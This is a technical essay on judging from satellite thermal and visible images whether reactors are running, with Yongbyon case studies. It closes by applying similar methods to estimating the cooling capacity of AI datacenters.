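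An image from a single morning can still be valuable, because it takes at least several weeks of irradiation to build up a useful concentration of plutonium in reactor fuel. A satellite that returns every few days would have several chances to observe a production run, weather permitting. Repeated images could also show how often a reactor stops. Power companies want to run their reactors continuously, so frequent shutdowns would, Zhang argues, raise the suspicion that the operators were removing fuel early for weapons.

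Pakistan's Khushab reactor was harder to assess because it is much smaller, at an estimated 40 to 70 MWt, and its fan-driven tower has several small vents. In February 2000 images from IKONOS, the first commercial satellite with 1-meter resolution, Zhang and von Hippel could barely make out vapor over some of the vents. They concluded that the reactor was operating. Even a faint plume is enough to show this, because a cold tower doesn't produce one. They also judged from the tower's size that the reactor's power was comparable to that of Israel's Dimona reactor, but this is an estimate of capacity and would be the same if the reactor were off.

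Dimona is in the Negev desert, and its cooling tower has only two vents. The reactor's power is uncertain, perhaps around 70 MWt. In such dry air, the plume may be very short or absent while the reactor runs, and Zhang and von Hippel expected it to be difficult to confirm a shutdown there from commercial images. More images from the same dry season would not help much, because the dry air would hide the plume in all of them. An image from a cold, humid morning would be more useful, particularly if another wet tower nearby had a plume, as the coal-fired plant at Lanzhou did.

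Some reactors that take their water from a river store it first in holding ponds, and a dry pond could suggest that the reactor has closed. But in a wet climate, such as that of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, rain keeps the ponds full whether the reactor runs or not. In a dry climate, an empty pond can also mislead. A Corona image from September 1969 shows one of three large ponds near China's Jiuquan reactor apparently dry, less than three years after the reactor started and long before its reported closure in the 1980s.

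### Cooling ponds and Chernobyl

Where a plant cools itself with a pond, the warm water covers an area that even coarse thermal sensors can map. Zhang and von Hippel estimate the area needed as

A ÷ P = ln r ÷ (K × ΔT)

r = (Td − Te) ÷ (Ti − Te)

A is the pond's area in square kilometers, and P is the heat it must release, in megawatts. Td is the temperature of the water the plant discharges, Ti is the temperature of the water it takes back in, and ΔT is the difference between them. Te is the temperature the pond would have if the plant were off. K is the heat each square kilometer of surface loses per degree above Te, usually 20 to 40 MW, and it depends on wind, temperature and humidity. The natural logarithm, ln, appears because water loses heat in proportion to how far its temperature is above Te. The water cools quickly near the outlet and more slowly after that, so the last few degrees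 of cooling take up most of the pond.

The Chernobyl estimate uses an assumed K of 30 and assumed temperatures of 35 °C at the outlet, 25 °C at the intake and 20 °C for an undisturbed pond. This makes r equal to 15 ÷ 5, or 3, and its natural logarithm 1.1, so the pond needs about 3.7 square kilometers per GWt of waste heat. The four reactors released about 8 GWt.

Multiplying the two gives 29 square kilometers, although Zhang and von Hippel print "about 20." The real pond covered about 22 square kilometers. Using a K of 40 instead of 30 gives almost exactly that area, so the formula is sound and the inputs were slightly off for a pond of that size.

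Landsat 5 imaged the pond on April 22, 1986, four days before the accident, and again on May 8. In the first image, warm water covered more than 10 square kilometers, or about 700 of the satellite's thermal pixels. In the second, the flow of warm water had stopped, which according to Zhang showed that all four reactors were off. Their fuel was still giving off decay heat, but after twelve days this was less than half a percent of full power, too little to make a visible difference to a pond built for 8 GWt.

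The pair of images shows how large the signal is. The accident was already public by May 8, so nobody had to infer the shutdown from that day's image. Neither pixel size nor sensitivity limits detection of a warm pond this large.

### Lakes, rivers and dilution

Lake Kyzyltash, in the Urals, cooled the reactors at Ozersk, the Soviet Union's first plutonium site. In *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, Jasani, Richter and colleagues compared Landsat 5 thermal images of the lake from August 1987 and May 1993. In 1987 a plume of warm water ran north along the eastern shore from behind a barrier that presumably separated the reactors' outlet from their intake. The plume was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. By 1993 all five plutonium reactors had reportedly shut down, but the plume was larger and up to 15 °C warmer than the lake.

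Jasani and colleagues concluded that the site was still operating, and that cooling a closed reactor could not account for so much heat. They thought the reactors might still be producing electricity. Zhang and von Hippel attribute the plume to reactors making tritium. Ozersk had two such reactors, Ruslan and Lyudmila, which kept running after 1990. The heat was good evidence that some reactor was on, but it did not show which.

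The bigger plume also does not imply more power. The lake is colder in May than in August, and cold water loses heat more slowly, so the same discharge stays warmer over a larger area. Jasani and colleagues suspected that silt had made the lake shallower, which would also change its temperatures.

In a river the current carries the heat away. The best images come from the Savannah River Site, where the C and L reactors discharged their cooling water through streams and swamps toward the Savannah River. An aircraft with a thermal sensor, flying at 1.2 km, recorded two hot streams about 4 km long. Together they covered more than half a square kilometer and were at least 5 °C warmer than the river. Each reactor ran at more than 2.5 GWt. Plumes from smaller reactors on narrow rivers are much harder to detect. Jasani and colleagues found no warm plume in the Kuryong River beside Yongbyon, where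 the river is narrower than a Landsat 5 pixel.

Operators can weaken the signal by mixing. At a temperature rise of 15 °C, 16 cubic meters of water a second carry away 1 GWt. To fall to ASTER's limit, the discharge has to mix with enough river water to bring the rise down by a factor of 75:

16 m³/s × 15 ÷ 0.2 = 1,200 m³/s

Zhang and von Hippel describe a long pipe with many holes, laid in deep water, that would release the warm water gradually so that it mixed before reaching the surface. Ordinary power stations use similar pipes to protect fish.

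Zhang and von Hippel apply the calculation to three underground reactors near Krasnoyarsk that discharged into the Yenisei, Russia's largest river. The reactors had a combined power of up to 6 GWt and would need a river flow of 7,200 cubic meters a second to keep the warming below ASTER's limit. They put the river's flow at some thousands of cubic meters a second and suggest that perfect mixing might have hidden the reactors. This seems optimistic, because at 3,000 cubic meters a second the whole river would warm by about 0.5 °C, which ASTER could detect by comparing the water upstream and downstream.

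A small reactor needs much less water to hide its heat from these satellites. For a 30 MWt reactor, which can make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, a river flow of 36 cubic meters a second is enough, and many rivers carry more than that.

### From "running" to "how much"

A plume or a patch of warm water is good evidence that a plant is running, but estimating the plant's power is much harder. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), warm water and warm air from cooling towers can reveal whether a reactor is on and can be correlated with its power. To establish that correlation, an analyst needs data from days when the power is already known, and for a secret reactor there may be none.

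Pond temperatures come closest to a direct measurement, since the heat a pond releases is roughly K times its area times its average temperature above Te. But without local weather measurements, K could be anywhere from 20 to 40. With the Chernobyl temperatures, one reactor's 2 GWt would warm 11 square kilometers if K is 20 and 5.5 if K is 40, so the same warm area could mean one reactor or two.

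In flowing water, the method can greatly underestimate a reactor's heat output. Half a square kilometer of water 5 °C above its normal temperature loses at most about 100 MW to the air, but the two Savannah River reactors released more than 5,000 MW. Parts of the streams were certainly more than 5 °C above normal, but even an average of 30 °C above normal would account for only 600 MW. The water carried the rest of the heat downstream.

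Currents also move the heat. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes how the Savannah River National Laboratory studied five American nuclear plants with the Multispectral Thermal Imager, a government satellite with 20-meter thermal pixels. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, wind-driven currents sometimes carried the warm water straight out to sea and sometimes along the shore past the plant's intake. The laboratory used computer models of the water's motion to interpret such images and had measurements from the plants to calibrate them. Even with the operators' cooperation, about two years of imaging produced only 10 to 33 clear images.

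Researchers from the Savannah River Site measured the temperature and size of cooling tower plumes at Plant Vogtle, a nuclear power station in Georgia with natural-draft towers. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports that the plume's highest infrared temperature fell clearly while one reactor was shutting down, in agreement with a calculation of the tower's heat balance. Measuring plume size worked less well. Volumes estimated from video cameras at three angles were typically 20 to 30% larger than the simulated ones, and one was twice as large.

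Temperature is a sensitive measure because warm saturated air carries so much water. For each kilogram of air that passes through a tower,

heat (kJ) = (To − Ti) + 2,400 × (Fo − Fi)

Fo and Fi are the fractions of water vapor by weight in the outgoing and incoming air. If the outside air is at 20 °C and 50% humidity, air leaving the tower at 30 °C carries away about 55 kJ per kilogram, and air leaving at 25 °C only about 34. Reading 25 °C instead of 30 °C lowers the estimated power by almost 40%. Errors of this size are realistic for fan-driven towers, where a sensor looking down at the vent also picks up fan blades, motors and supports. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues found in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (2009) that such images need corrections of about 1 to 9 °C.

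The most detailed test of plume size was done at a gas-fired power plant in the southeastern United States, with a fan-driven tower of twelve cells. Researchers photographed its plume with eight ground cameras and calculated 289 plume volumes from the images. For each volume, they raised the exhaust temperature in a model until the simulated plume matched the real one in size, then took the corresponding heat output. The model's average was 343 MW, about 10% below the measured 378 MW. For single plumes the typical error was 103 MW, more than a quarter of the average output. The researchers attributed most of it to uncertain weather data, especially humidity, which they took from airports in the region.

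Satellite images give less accurate estimates than eight cameras around a tower. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* trained machine-learning models on satellite images of power plants, most of them coal-fired, with plumes from natural-draft towers or from smokestacks with wet pollution controls. The models estimated whether a plant was on and what fraction of its capacity it was using, from 0 to 1. In one set of external checks on single images, the typical error in that fraction was 0.22 to 0.27, so a plant at half power could easily look like one at a quarter or three quarters. In a second set, the error was 0.39 to 0.52, and the estimates were on average 0.3 to 0.4 too low. Underestimates are especially likely in hot, dry regions because plumes there are small or absent.

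Averaging many images reduces the random part of such errors, as it did at the gas plant, but not the bias from a dry climate. The satellites all pass in the morning, at around 11 a.m. on average, so a plant that runs harder at night would look less busy than it is.

### Which datacenters leave these signs

Datacenters with evaporative cooling towers produce the same kind of cloud. Google's photographs of its site at The Dalles, Oregon, show white plumes above the towers. The plumes are small compared with a reactor's. The gas plant's tower released about 0.4 MW for each square meter of fan opening, and at that rate a 100 MW datacenter needs about 250 square meters of openings, usually divided among many small cells. A visible-light image with half-meter pixels would easily show vapor over them in cool, damp weather. Landsat 8 might miss it, because if air 10 °C warmer than the ground filled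 only the openings, the temperature of a 100-meter thermal pixel would rise by just 0.25 °C.

Vapor there would show that the cooling system is rejecting heat, but not that the chips are busy, since a hall of idle machines still needs cooling. The number of cells with plumes is also a poor guide to load, because operators often save electricity by running more fans at a lower speed instead of a few at full speed.

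Some datacenters evaporate water without making a visible plume. In direct evaporative cooling, fans pull outside air through wet pads and blow it past the computers. The air is humid when it enters the hall, but the machines warm it by 10 °C or more, so it is well below saturation when it leaves. Meta built its site at Prineville, Oregon, this way. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, relies mainly on outside air and adds water for a few hours on warm days, when a plume would be least likely to form. At such sites, water withdrawals may be a better signature than plumes.

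The best-known of the few datacenters that discharge warm water is Google's at Hamina, Finland, in a former paper mill on the Gulf of Finland. It takes in cold seawater, warms it in heat exchangers, and mixes it with more seawater before returning it. If 100 MW of heat went into the sea unmixed, and the warm water floated on top and cooled as it did at Chernobyl, the patch would cover about 0.4 square kilometers, or nearly 40 Landsat 8 pixels, which should be detectable. Diluting the same discharge to below Landsat 8's detection limit of 0.4 °C would take about 60 cubic meters of seawater a second. Google presumably mixes the water to protect the gulf, but this also weakens the thermal signal, as discharging through a pipe with many holes would for a reactor.

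Cooling water drawn from deep in a lake can also hide a site's heat from thermal satellites. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, where researchers trained the Apertus language model on the Alps machine, uses water from about 45 meters down in Lake Lugano, which stays near 6 °C all year. Even after warming by 10 °C, that water is colder than the lake's surface in summer, so it would tend to sink below the surface layer, where a thermal satellite would not detect it. In winter, when the surface is about as cold as the depths, the warmed water would float. But the center's heat is only around 10 MW, which by the pond formula would warm about 0.04 square kilometers, or four Landsat 8 pixels.

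The largest new AI campuses mostly use dry cooling, which produces neither a vapor plume nor a warmed pond or river. At Stargate Abilene in Texas and at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, fans blow outside air over closed coils. The air picks up heat but no water, so no droplets form. The warm air is transparent to a satellite's thermal sensor, like the air above a reactor's dry cooling tower, but the sensor can record the temperature of solid surfaces such as coils, fan blades and housings.

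A cloud over a dry-cooled campus may come from power generation rather than cooling. Abilene has its own gas-fired power plant, and burning natural gas produces water vapor, which can condense above the stacks in cold weather. A plume there would show that the generators were running. The absence of a plume would not show that the computers were off, because the campus also has a grid connection.

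## How well analysts have read the Yongbyon reactors

For years, analysts have had little evidence from Yongbyon besides vapor and warm water. Two reactors stand close together there on the bank of the Kuryong River. The older "5 MWe" reactor gives off about 25 MW of heat at full power, and the newer light-water reactor has a nominal power of 100 MW.

Outsiders have rarely been able to check their judgments on the spot. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), its inspectors were at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002 and from July 2007 to April 2009, but in both periods North Korea had agreed to keep the reactor they were watching off. Siegfried Hecker provided the clearest outside confirmation since 1994 that it was on, after seeing the control-room dials in January 2004. Since April 2009 nearly all the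 evidence has come from a distance. The main exception is a November 2010 tour, when North Korea showed Hecker and two colleagues a new centrifuge plant and the light-water reactor, then under construction. The older reactor was shut down at the time, so they could not test whether outsiders can recognize a running one. For the years since, analysts can test a judgment only by comparing it with other people's judgments about the same weeks and by seeing what happened later.

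### From a tower to a river

The older reactor originally released its heat through a concrete cooling tower, so a vapor plume was the obvious sign of operation. North Korea shut the reactor down in July 2007 under an agreement with five other countries, including the United States. On June 27, 2008, it blew up the tower in front of invited television crews.

The televised demolition of the cooling tower did little to reduce North Korea's capacity to run the reactor. At full power, the reactor needs about 0.6 cubic meters of river water a second if the water warms by 10 °C, and a pipe 60 cm across can carry that. North Korea never rebuilt the tower, so a plume above it could no longer show that the reactor was running. In April 2013 the country announced that it would restart the reactor, and that August satellite images showed steam beside the turbine building and water running from an outlet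 into the river. The IAEA judged both signs consistent with operation.

River cooling also gave analysts weaker evidence that the reactor was running. A wet tower makes a plume only if the water in it is warm, but water pouring from a pipe shows only that pumps are running, and an operator can test pumps while the reactor is cold. To conclude that the reactor is on, an analyst also needs a sign that the water is warm, such as melted river ice in the Korean winter.

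For example, Liu and Bermudez describe the January 2017 restart in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, an article for 38 North, a website about North Korea. They first saw signs that the operators were preparing to start up after unloading spent fuel. An image from January 22 then showed water coming from the reactor's outlet and a strip of open water downstream in the mostly frozen river. They concluded that the reactor was very likely operating.

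They would not estimate its power, because they did not know the flow or the temperature rise. The size of the opening could at best give a minimum power. In hard frost, open water might lose around 300 watts per square meter to the air, so 25 MW could keep at most about 80,000 square meters free of ice. An opening a tenth that size would need 2.5 MW, but the reactor could still be at full power, with the water carrying most of its heat away under the ice.

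In August 2017 the IAEA again cited steam and an outflow of cooling water as signs that the reactor was running. Yonhap's *Increased activity, new construction seen at N. Korea's Yongbyon nuclear research site* (2017) quotes the IAEA's forecast that, judging by past cycles, the current one could be expected to last until late 2017. It lasted longer, since the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored sanctions on North Korea, found that the reactor stopped for only a few days at a time in February, March and April 2018, not long enough to unload the fuel. The IAEA was right that the reactor was on, but earlier cycles were a poor guide to when it would stop.

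### The 2018 shutdown and the argument of February 2019

On July 31, 2018, a satellite photographed a weak flow from the reactor's outlet pipe. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2018) concluded that the reactor was most likely off and that the operators were removing leftover heat. The article also partly withdrew an earlier observation. 38 North had reported that faint swirls near a new pump house by the river were water from the pump house, which it thought might serve as a less conspicuous outfall. Now that the old pipe was in use again, it allowed that the swirls might be still water from a dredged channel mixing with the muddier river.

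The IAEA dated the shutdown later. It found that the reactor was "not in continuous operation" from mid-August to late November 2018 and that signs of operation ceased in early December, as quoted in *Yongbyon's Status during the Trump-Kim Summits* from Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. This suggests that the reactor was still running more or less normally until mid-August. Yet in 2021, 38 North still gave spring 2018 as the last time it had seen signs of operation.

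Both may have been right about the days they looked at. The reactor often shuts down for a few days, and July 31 could have fallen during one of those shutdowns. Leftover heat fits a recent shutdown better than one in spring. Twelve days after a shutdown, decay heat is below half a percent of full power, or less than 125 kW for this reactor. Three liters of water a second, warmed by 10 °C, would carry that away. The operators may have pumped far more than they needed to, so the flow can't be used to date the shutdown.

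The dating matters because of the plutonium. Four more months at 25 MWt would add about 2.7 kg:

25 MWt × 120 days × 0.9 g = 2.7 kg

That is nearly half of the 6 kg that Park and Glaser count as enough for one weapon. At lower power, the amount would be smaller.

Shortly before Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi in February 2019, some people claimed that the reactor was running. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2019) disputed this with images from February 11 and 21, which showed no steam at the generator hall and no hot water at the outlet. Moving vehicles and swept roads showed only that people were looking after the site. Part of the river was free of ice even though both reactors appeared to be off, so open water is good evidence that a reactor is running only when it starts at the outlet pipe.

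Later evidence supports this judgment. In its August 2019 report, the IAEA agreed that the reactor had been off since early December, long enough for the operators to unload the old fuel and load new fuel. Further evidence came in 2021 from the plant that makes steam for the Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea separates plutonium from spent fuel. The steam plant ran from mid-February to early July, which the IAEA judged was about the time needed to process a full core. This evidence also comes from satellite images, but it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the outlet pipe.

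### The restart of 2021

The next restart came as that campaign ended. The IAEA reported signs of operation since early July 2021, including a discharge of cooling water, the first such signs since late 2018 (Taipei Times, 2021). 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021) found water flowing through a new channel into the river on August 25, but no steam from the generator building, which had emitted steam in earlier periods of operation.

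The missing steam weakened the case that the reactor was running but did not refute it. The reactor can run without its turbine, because the operators can send all the heat to the river, and hot summer air hides small steam leaks. But with no steam and no ice, the evidence in August was mainly moving water, and a long pump test could have looked similar.

Winter images provided better evidence. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* (2022) used images from Landsat 7 on January 27 and Landsat 8 on February 4, 2022. Both showed a semicircle of open water at the outlet in an otherwise frozen river, up to 3 °C warmer than its surroundings. Jasani and colleagues had found no warm plume in the same river with Landsat 5, which had larger thermal pixels. Part of the 3 °C difference probably comes from comparing water with ice, because open water cannot be much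 colder than 0 °C, while the surface of ice takes on the temperature of the freezing air above it. The thermal images therefore add less to an ordinary photograph of the open water than the 3 °C difference suggests.

Snow on roofs has been harder to interpret. In the same images, snow had melted on the Radiochemical Laboratory, its steam plant and the uranium enrichment plant. Beyond Parallel attributed this to dark roofs, shelter from the wind and people working inside, and thought the snow would have melted much faster if the buildings had been operating. In March 2025, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) counted melted snow at the enrichment plant as a sign of activity. Neither analysis was based on a measured rate of melting.

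### The light-water reactor, step by step

The IAEA's assessment of the light-water reactor is the best example of careful inference in the record, because the agency published each step at the time. From mid-October 2023 it saw a strong outflow from the reactor's cooling system. On November 22 Rafael Grossi, its director general, told the agency's board that this was consistent with commissioning, the testing that precedes regular operation. A month later the IAEA (2023) announced that the water was warm, which it took as a sign that the reactor had reached criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. It said it could not confirm this without access.

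The agency's 2024 report cites evidence that the discharged water was warm. During cold weather in mid-December, ice melted in the river and steam rose from the outflow. Until then, the agency had seen only that water was flowing, and had drawn a weaker conclusion.

Warm water alone does not prove that a reactor has reached criticality. Engineers commissioning a pressurized-water reactor, the most common light-water type, usually heat its water with friction from its pumps before the chain reaction starts. Some of that heat could reach a river. Pump heating becomes a less plausible explanation the longer the discharge continues, and this discharge was strong and almost continuous until mid-March 2024. The reactor then stopped for about 30 days and ran intermittently from mid-April. According to the IAEA, it operated for about 70% of the time between August 2024 and August 2025.

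Different observers gave similar dates for the next halt. The IAEA put its start in early August 2025. Burkhard and Bridges, working from commercial images, last saw an outflow on August 8. They saw water again on November 13, then none for several days, and a steady flow from November 24. On December 5 snow had melted around the discharge point and, slightly, on the roof of the reactor's turbine building. In March 2026 Grossi described a halt from August to November followed by signs of a restart, according to VOA's *IAEA "북한 영변 핵시설 가동 지속…강선 농축시설도 운영 중"* (2026). These observers are not fully independent, since they all work mostly from satellite images of the same outlet.

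The IAEA based its report of August 28, 2026, on satellite images and public material, including North Korean press photographs (The Straits Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*). In its September response, the EU (2026) referred to the continued operation of both reactors. On November 18, Grossi told the board that the older reactor was probably still running, in its seventh fuel cycle, and that the light-water reactor had been operating since April (Head Topics, *IAEA reports North Korea expands Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant*, 2026). If the light-water reactor had been operating only since April, it must have stopped at least once more after the restart of November 2025.

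### The CSIS study of thermal images

Most of these judgments came from ordinary photographs of water, steam and ice. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* tested whether free thermal images could do the same job. Its analysts used 29 daytime images from Landsat 8 and 9, taken from January 2022 to March 2024 at roughly one a month. They converted each image to surface temperatures, which they scaled so that they could compare summer with winter. Then they looked for warm patches over the reactors or in the river, and compared what they found with outside reports of when the reactors ran.

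Strong patterns appeared at one or both reactors in eight months: April, June, July, September and December 2022, and July, October and December 2023. The reactor building was warm in some of these months, and in the two Decembers the river was also warm at and downstream of the discharge point. Seven months had only weak patterns even though at least one reactor was reportedly on: January, May, August and October 2022, March and November 2023, and January 2024. February 7, 2023 had no distinguishable pattern, although water had been coming from the older reactor's outlet three days earlier.

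Beyond Parallel thinks the most likely explanation for the misses is that Landsat is not sensitive enough. It also suggests that the reactor may have been at very low power, or that the reports of operation may be wrong by a few days. The reactor could also have just started, since it needs hours or days to warm its surroundings.

The study found no false positives, meaning that no strong pattern appeared when the reactors were reportedly off. Beyond Parallel concluded that an analyst who sees a strong pattern can reasonably infer that the reactors are running, even with no other information.

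That conclusion rests on three images: November 11, 2022, April 17, 2023, and September 27, 2023. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positive in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With three images, the study can rule out with 95% confidence only that strong patterns appear in more than about 63% of images of a cold reactor. A fourth image would lower this limit to 53%.

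The April image is also doubtful. The UN panel reported an interruption in the middle of that month, but Landsat passed while water was coming from the outlet, which is the usual sign that the reactor is on. The water flowed from April 12 until April 20. Without that image, only two remain and the bound rises to 78%. The weak pattern on April 17 would then count as another miss.

Beyond Parallel's study of the Trump-Kim summits includes five images from December 2018 to May 2019, when both reactors were off, and three from March, April and June 2018, when the older reactor was reportedly on. None of the eight images has a strong pattern at the reactors. The table combines the two studies and leaves out the months that Beyond Parallel does not explicitly classify.

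| Period | Reported status | Images | Strong pattern | Weak or no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | At least one reactor on | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2022–2024 | Older reactor off or interrupted | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | Older reactor on | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018–2019 | Both reactors off | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With eight images of inactive reactors, the upper bound on the false-positive rate drops to 31%. If the reactors' status had no effect on the images, the chance that none of the "off" images would show a strong pattern would be 17% for the 2022–2024 images alone and 3% for both studies together. The signal is therefore probably real, but it is weak, since fewer than half of the images of running reactors show it strongly.

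The season is also a problem, because all eight "off" images were taken between late September and May. In July 2022 and July 2023, the strong patterns were over the reactor building, at the time of year when the sun heats roofs most, and neither study has a summer image of the older reactor switched off. The closest substitute is an image from June 1, 2018, when the idle light-water reactor next door had no strong pattern. That is some reassurance, but it comes from a single day and a different building.

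Beyond Parallel notes that low water in winter exposes rocks and sand in the river, which warm in the sun and can cause false positives. It attributed a warm patch just south of the reactors on January 11, 2022 to this effect. In December 2022 and 2023, it interpreted warm patches in the river as cooling water after checking that other sources reported the reactors running. Without those sources, an analyst could easily have mistaken sun-warmed ground for cooling water, or the reverse. This casts doubt on the claim that a strong thermal pattern is enough evidence by itself.

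The study compares its thermal images with reports of the reactors' status, which may be wrong. These came from the UN panel, 38 North, press reports of what officials had told journalists, and the study's own interviews. Much of this evidence rests on satellite photographs of the outlet pipe, so a "false negative" in the study is often a disagreement between two kinds of image. If the pumps were running while the reactor was barely on, the thermal image could be more accurate.

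The summit study also contains something close to a false positive. According to its summary, warm patches that grew more concentrated after the failed Hanoi summit suggest "a restart of all operations at Yongbyon." But its images show no strong pattern at either reactor through May 2019, and the IAEA saw no sign of the older reactor operating until July 2021. The growing warmth was at the Radiochemical Laboratory, where the study notes that the valley traps heat and the roof absorbs it. The images run from February to May, when sunlight grows stronger.

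### The new walls and roof of 2025

In 2025 North Korea renovated the older reactor's building. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that rust and soil covered the roof and walls in a February image but were gone in one from July. In Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, the analyst Bruce Songhak Chung cites a later 38 North report that workers replaced and repainted the outer walls and roof between April and August.

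Chung then found that the building looked cold. On December 21, 2025, Landsat 9 measured its surface at −5 to −6 °C and the river at 0 to −1 °C. A month later, on a day with an average temperature of −11 °C, the building's surface was −14 to −15 °C, about the same as the forest across the river. But the reactor still seemed to be running. Burkhard and Bridges had seen hot water leaving its outlet and steam above its turbine building on December 5, and Chung saw melted snow and ice along the riverbank in late January. He thinks the most likely cause is thermal cladding, but leaves open whether North Korea wanted to save heat or to hide it from satellites.

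Most unheated roofs would be colder than the river on a winter day well below freezing, because the water stays close to 0 °C. On December 21, the surroundings ranged from −2 to −7 °C, and the building was toward the cold end of that range. It is more unusual that the building showed no warming from the morning sun. The building is also smaller than Landsat's 100-meter thermal pixel, so the figures blend it with the ground next to it.

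Cladding could have had an effect of about the right size. By the roof heat balance used for the Portsmouth enrichment plant, if the hall were at 20 °C and the outside air at −6 °C, 10 cm of modern foam would reduce the roof's temperature from about 6.5 °C above the air to 0.5 °C above it. The hall temperature is a guess, and insulation has the same effect on the roof whatever the reason for installing it.

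A cleaner surface might explain as much, provided only that the new roof is paler than the old one. On a winter morning at this latitude, sunlight supplies roughly 300 watts per square meter. A rusty, dirty roof might absorb 80% of it and a light new one 30%. The new roof would then absorb 150 watts per square meter less, making it about 10 °C cooler in calm air and perhaps 5 °C cooler in wind.

Chung's readings could also be wrong because the surface's emissivity changed. At these temperatures, a drop in emissivity of about 9% would make the surface look some 5 °C colder. Exposing bare metal could easily cause such a drop, but most paints, whatever their color, emit about as well as rust does. Since the workers reportedly painted the building, a change in emissivity is the least likely of the three explanations, unless the paint was metallic.

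A thermal image taken before dawn would help distinguish between these causes. If the building still looked as cold as unheated buildings nearby, insulation would be the better explanation. Snow would be another test, since it stays longer on an insulated roof regardless of emissivity.

North Korea may have repaired and insulated the reactor hall to hide signs of operation, but this would have achieved little. The building's surface was already an unreliable sign, and the outlet, which analysts watch, still discharged warm water in plain view. North Korea also had ordinary reasons for the work. The hall was decades old and had been neglected for years, and the work was part of a modernization of the whole site that 38 North was still following in November 2025.

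### Power, purpose and the days between images

Analysts have never been able to determine the power of either reactor from any of these signs. If the light-water reactor ran for 70% of the year to August 2025 at its full 100 MWt, Park and Glaser's model implies about 8 to 11 kg of plutonium in its fuel. At a quarter of that power, the model implies roughly 2 to 3 kg. Burkhard and Bridges think that full power is unlikely and estimate "several kilograms."

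The uncertainty is even larger for the older reactor. Its sixth fuel cycle ran from July 2021 to August 2024, a little over 1,100 days. Running continuously at 25 MWt, it would have made about 25 kg of plutonium. Burkhard and Bridges think 4 to 6 kg is a reasonable estimate of what North Korea separated from that fuel in 2025. If they are right and the operators processed all the fuel, the reactor averaged only about 4 to 6 MWt, around a fifth of its full power, over three years when analysts mostly described it simply as operating. Shutdowns account for only a small part of the gap. Either the reactor ran far below its rating or the estimate is too low, and an open outlet pipe would look much the same in both cases.

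Cooling water also can't show why a reactor is running or why it stopped. In late September and early October 2023 the older reactor was off for up to 26 days, long enough that the operators might have been unloading fuel for weapons. The IAEA judged the stop consistent with past cycles, and the steam plant at the separate Radiochemical Laboratory stayed idle for at least the next ten months, so there was no sign of anyone processing the fuel. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un spoke of atomic power stations as a cure for the country's electricity shortage, but the light-water reactor's warm discharge is compatible with both generating electricity and making plutonium.

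North Korea has confirmed one outside judgment about what a Yongbyon building was for, though the building was not a reactor. In June 2025 the IAEA raised concerns about a new building there, and the Institute for Science and International Security located it. The building measured 117 by 45 meters, almost the same size as the suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, and North Korea later added six cooling units and heavy security. In June 2026 North Korea published photographs of Kim inside, with centrifuges on two floors. Grossi called the interior consistent with what the agency had observed from outside, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*.

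Cooling equipment has been a less reliable sign that an enrichment plant is running. Burkhard and Bridges report that North Korea removed one of the six cooling units at Yongbyon's older enrichment plant in 2020 and the other five in 2021, which led 38 North to ask whether the plant had stopped. But in its 2024 report, the IAEA found indications that the plant was operating. It is unclear how North Korea now keeps the plant at a constant temperature.

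Thermal images can easily miss short shutdowns. The IAEA counted eleven shutdowns of the older reactor between August 2023 and August 2024, each lasting a few days. One thermal image a month has about a one in ten chance of catching a particular three-day shutdown. Landsat 8 and 9 together pass every eight days, which raises the chance to about three in eight if the sky is clear. The sky is often not clear, and Beyond Parallel found no usable Landsat 8 images for six of the fourteen months it checked around the two summits.

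Refueling the older reactor is hard to hide because unloading its whole core takes a long time. The IAEA recorded that North Korea shut it down in August 2024 to refuel and restarted it in mid-October. The light-water reactor may be harder to monitor. Burkhard and Bridges point out that if its operators make plutonium in separate uranium targets, they can swap the targets without refueling the core or shutting down for long.

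## Estimating a datacenter's capacity from its cooling equipment

At Yongbyon, analysts could often tell that a reactor was running but never how much power it was producing. With datacenters, outsiders have had more success estimating how much computing equipment a site can power and cool. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which counts and measures outdoor cooling equipment. A company that wants to run 100 MW of chips has to install enough fans to remove their heat on the hottest day of the year, and a satellite can photograph the fans whether or not they are turning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) calls chillers on this scale hard to hide.

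### Recognizing a site and its equipment

The search for a datacenter usually starts with a company announcement, news story or permit that gives a rough location. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers read that Amazon had datacenters in Madison County, Mississippi, looked there for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

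Large warehouses and factories can look like datacenters from above, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators (usually diesel) along its side, and an electrical substation. In the United States, the substation looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. In China, a building often encloses it, leaving only the cables visible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

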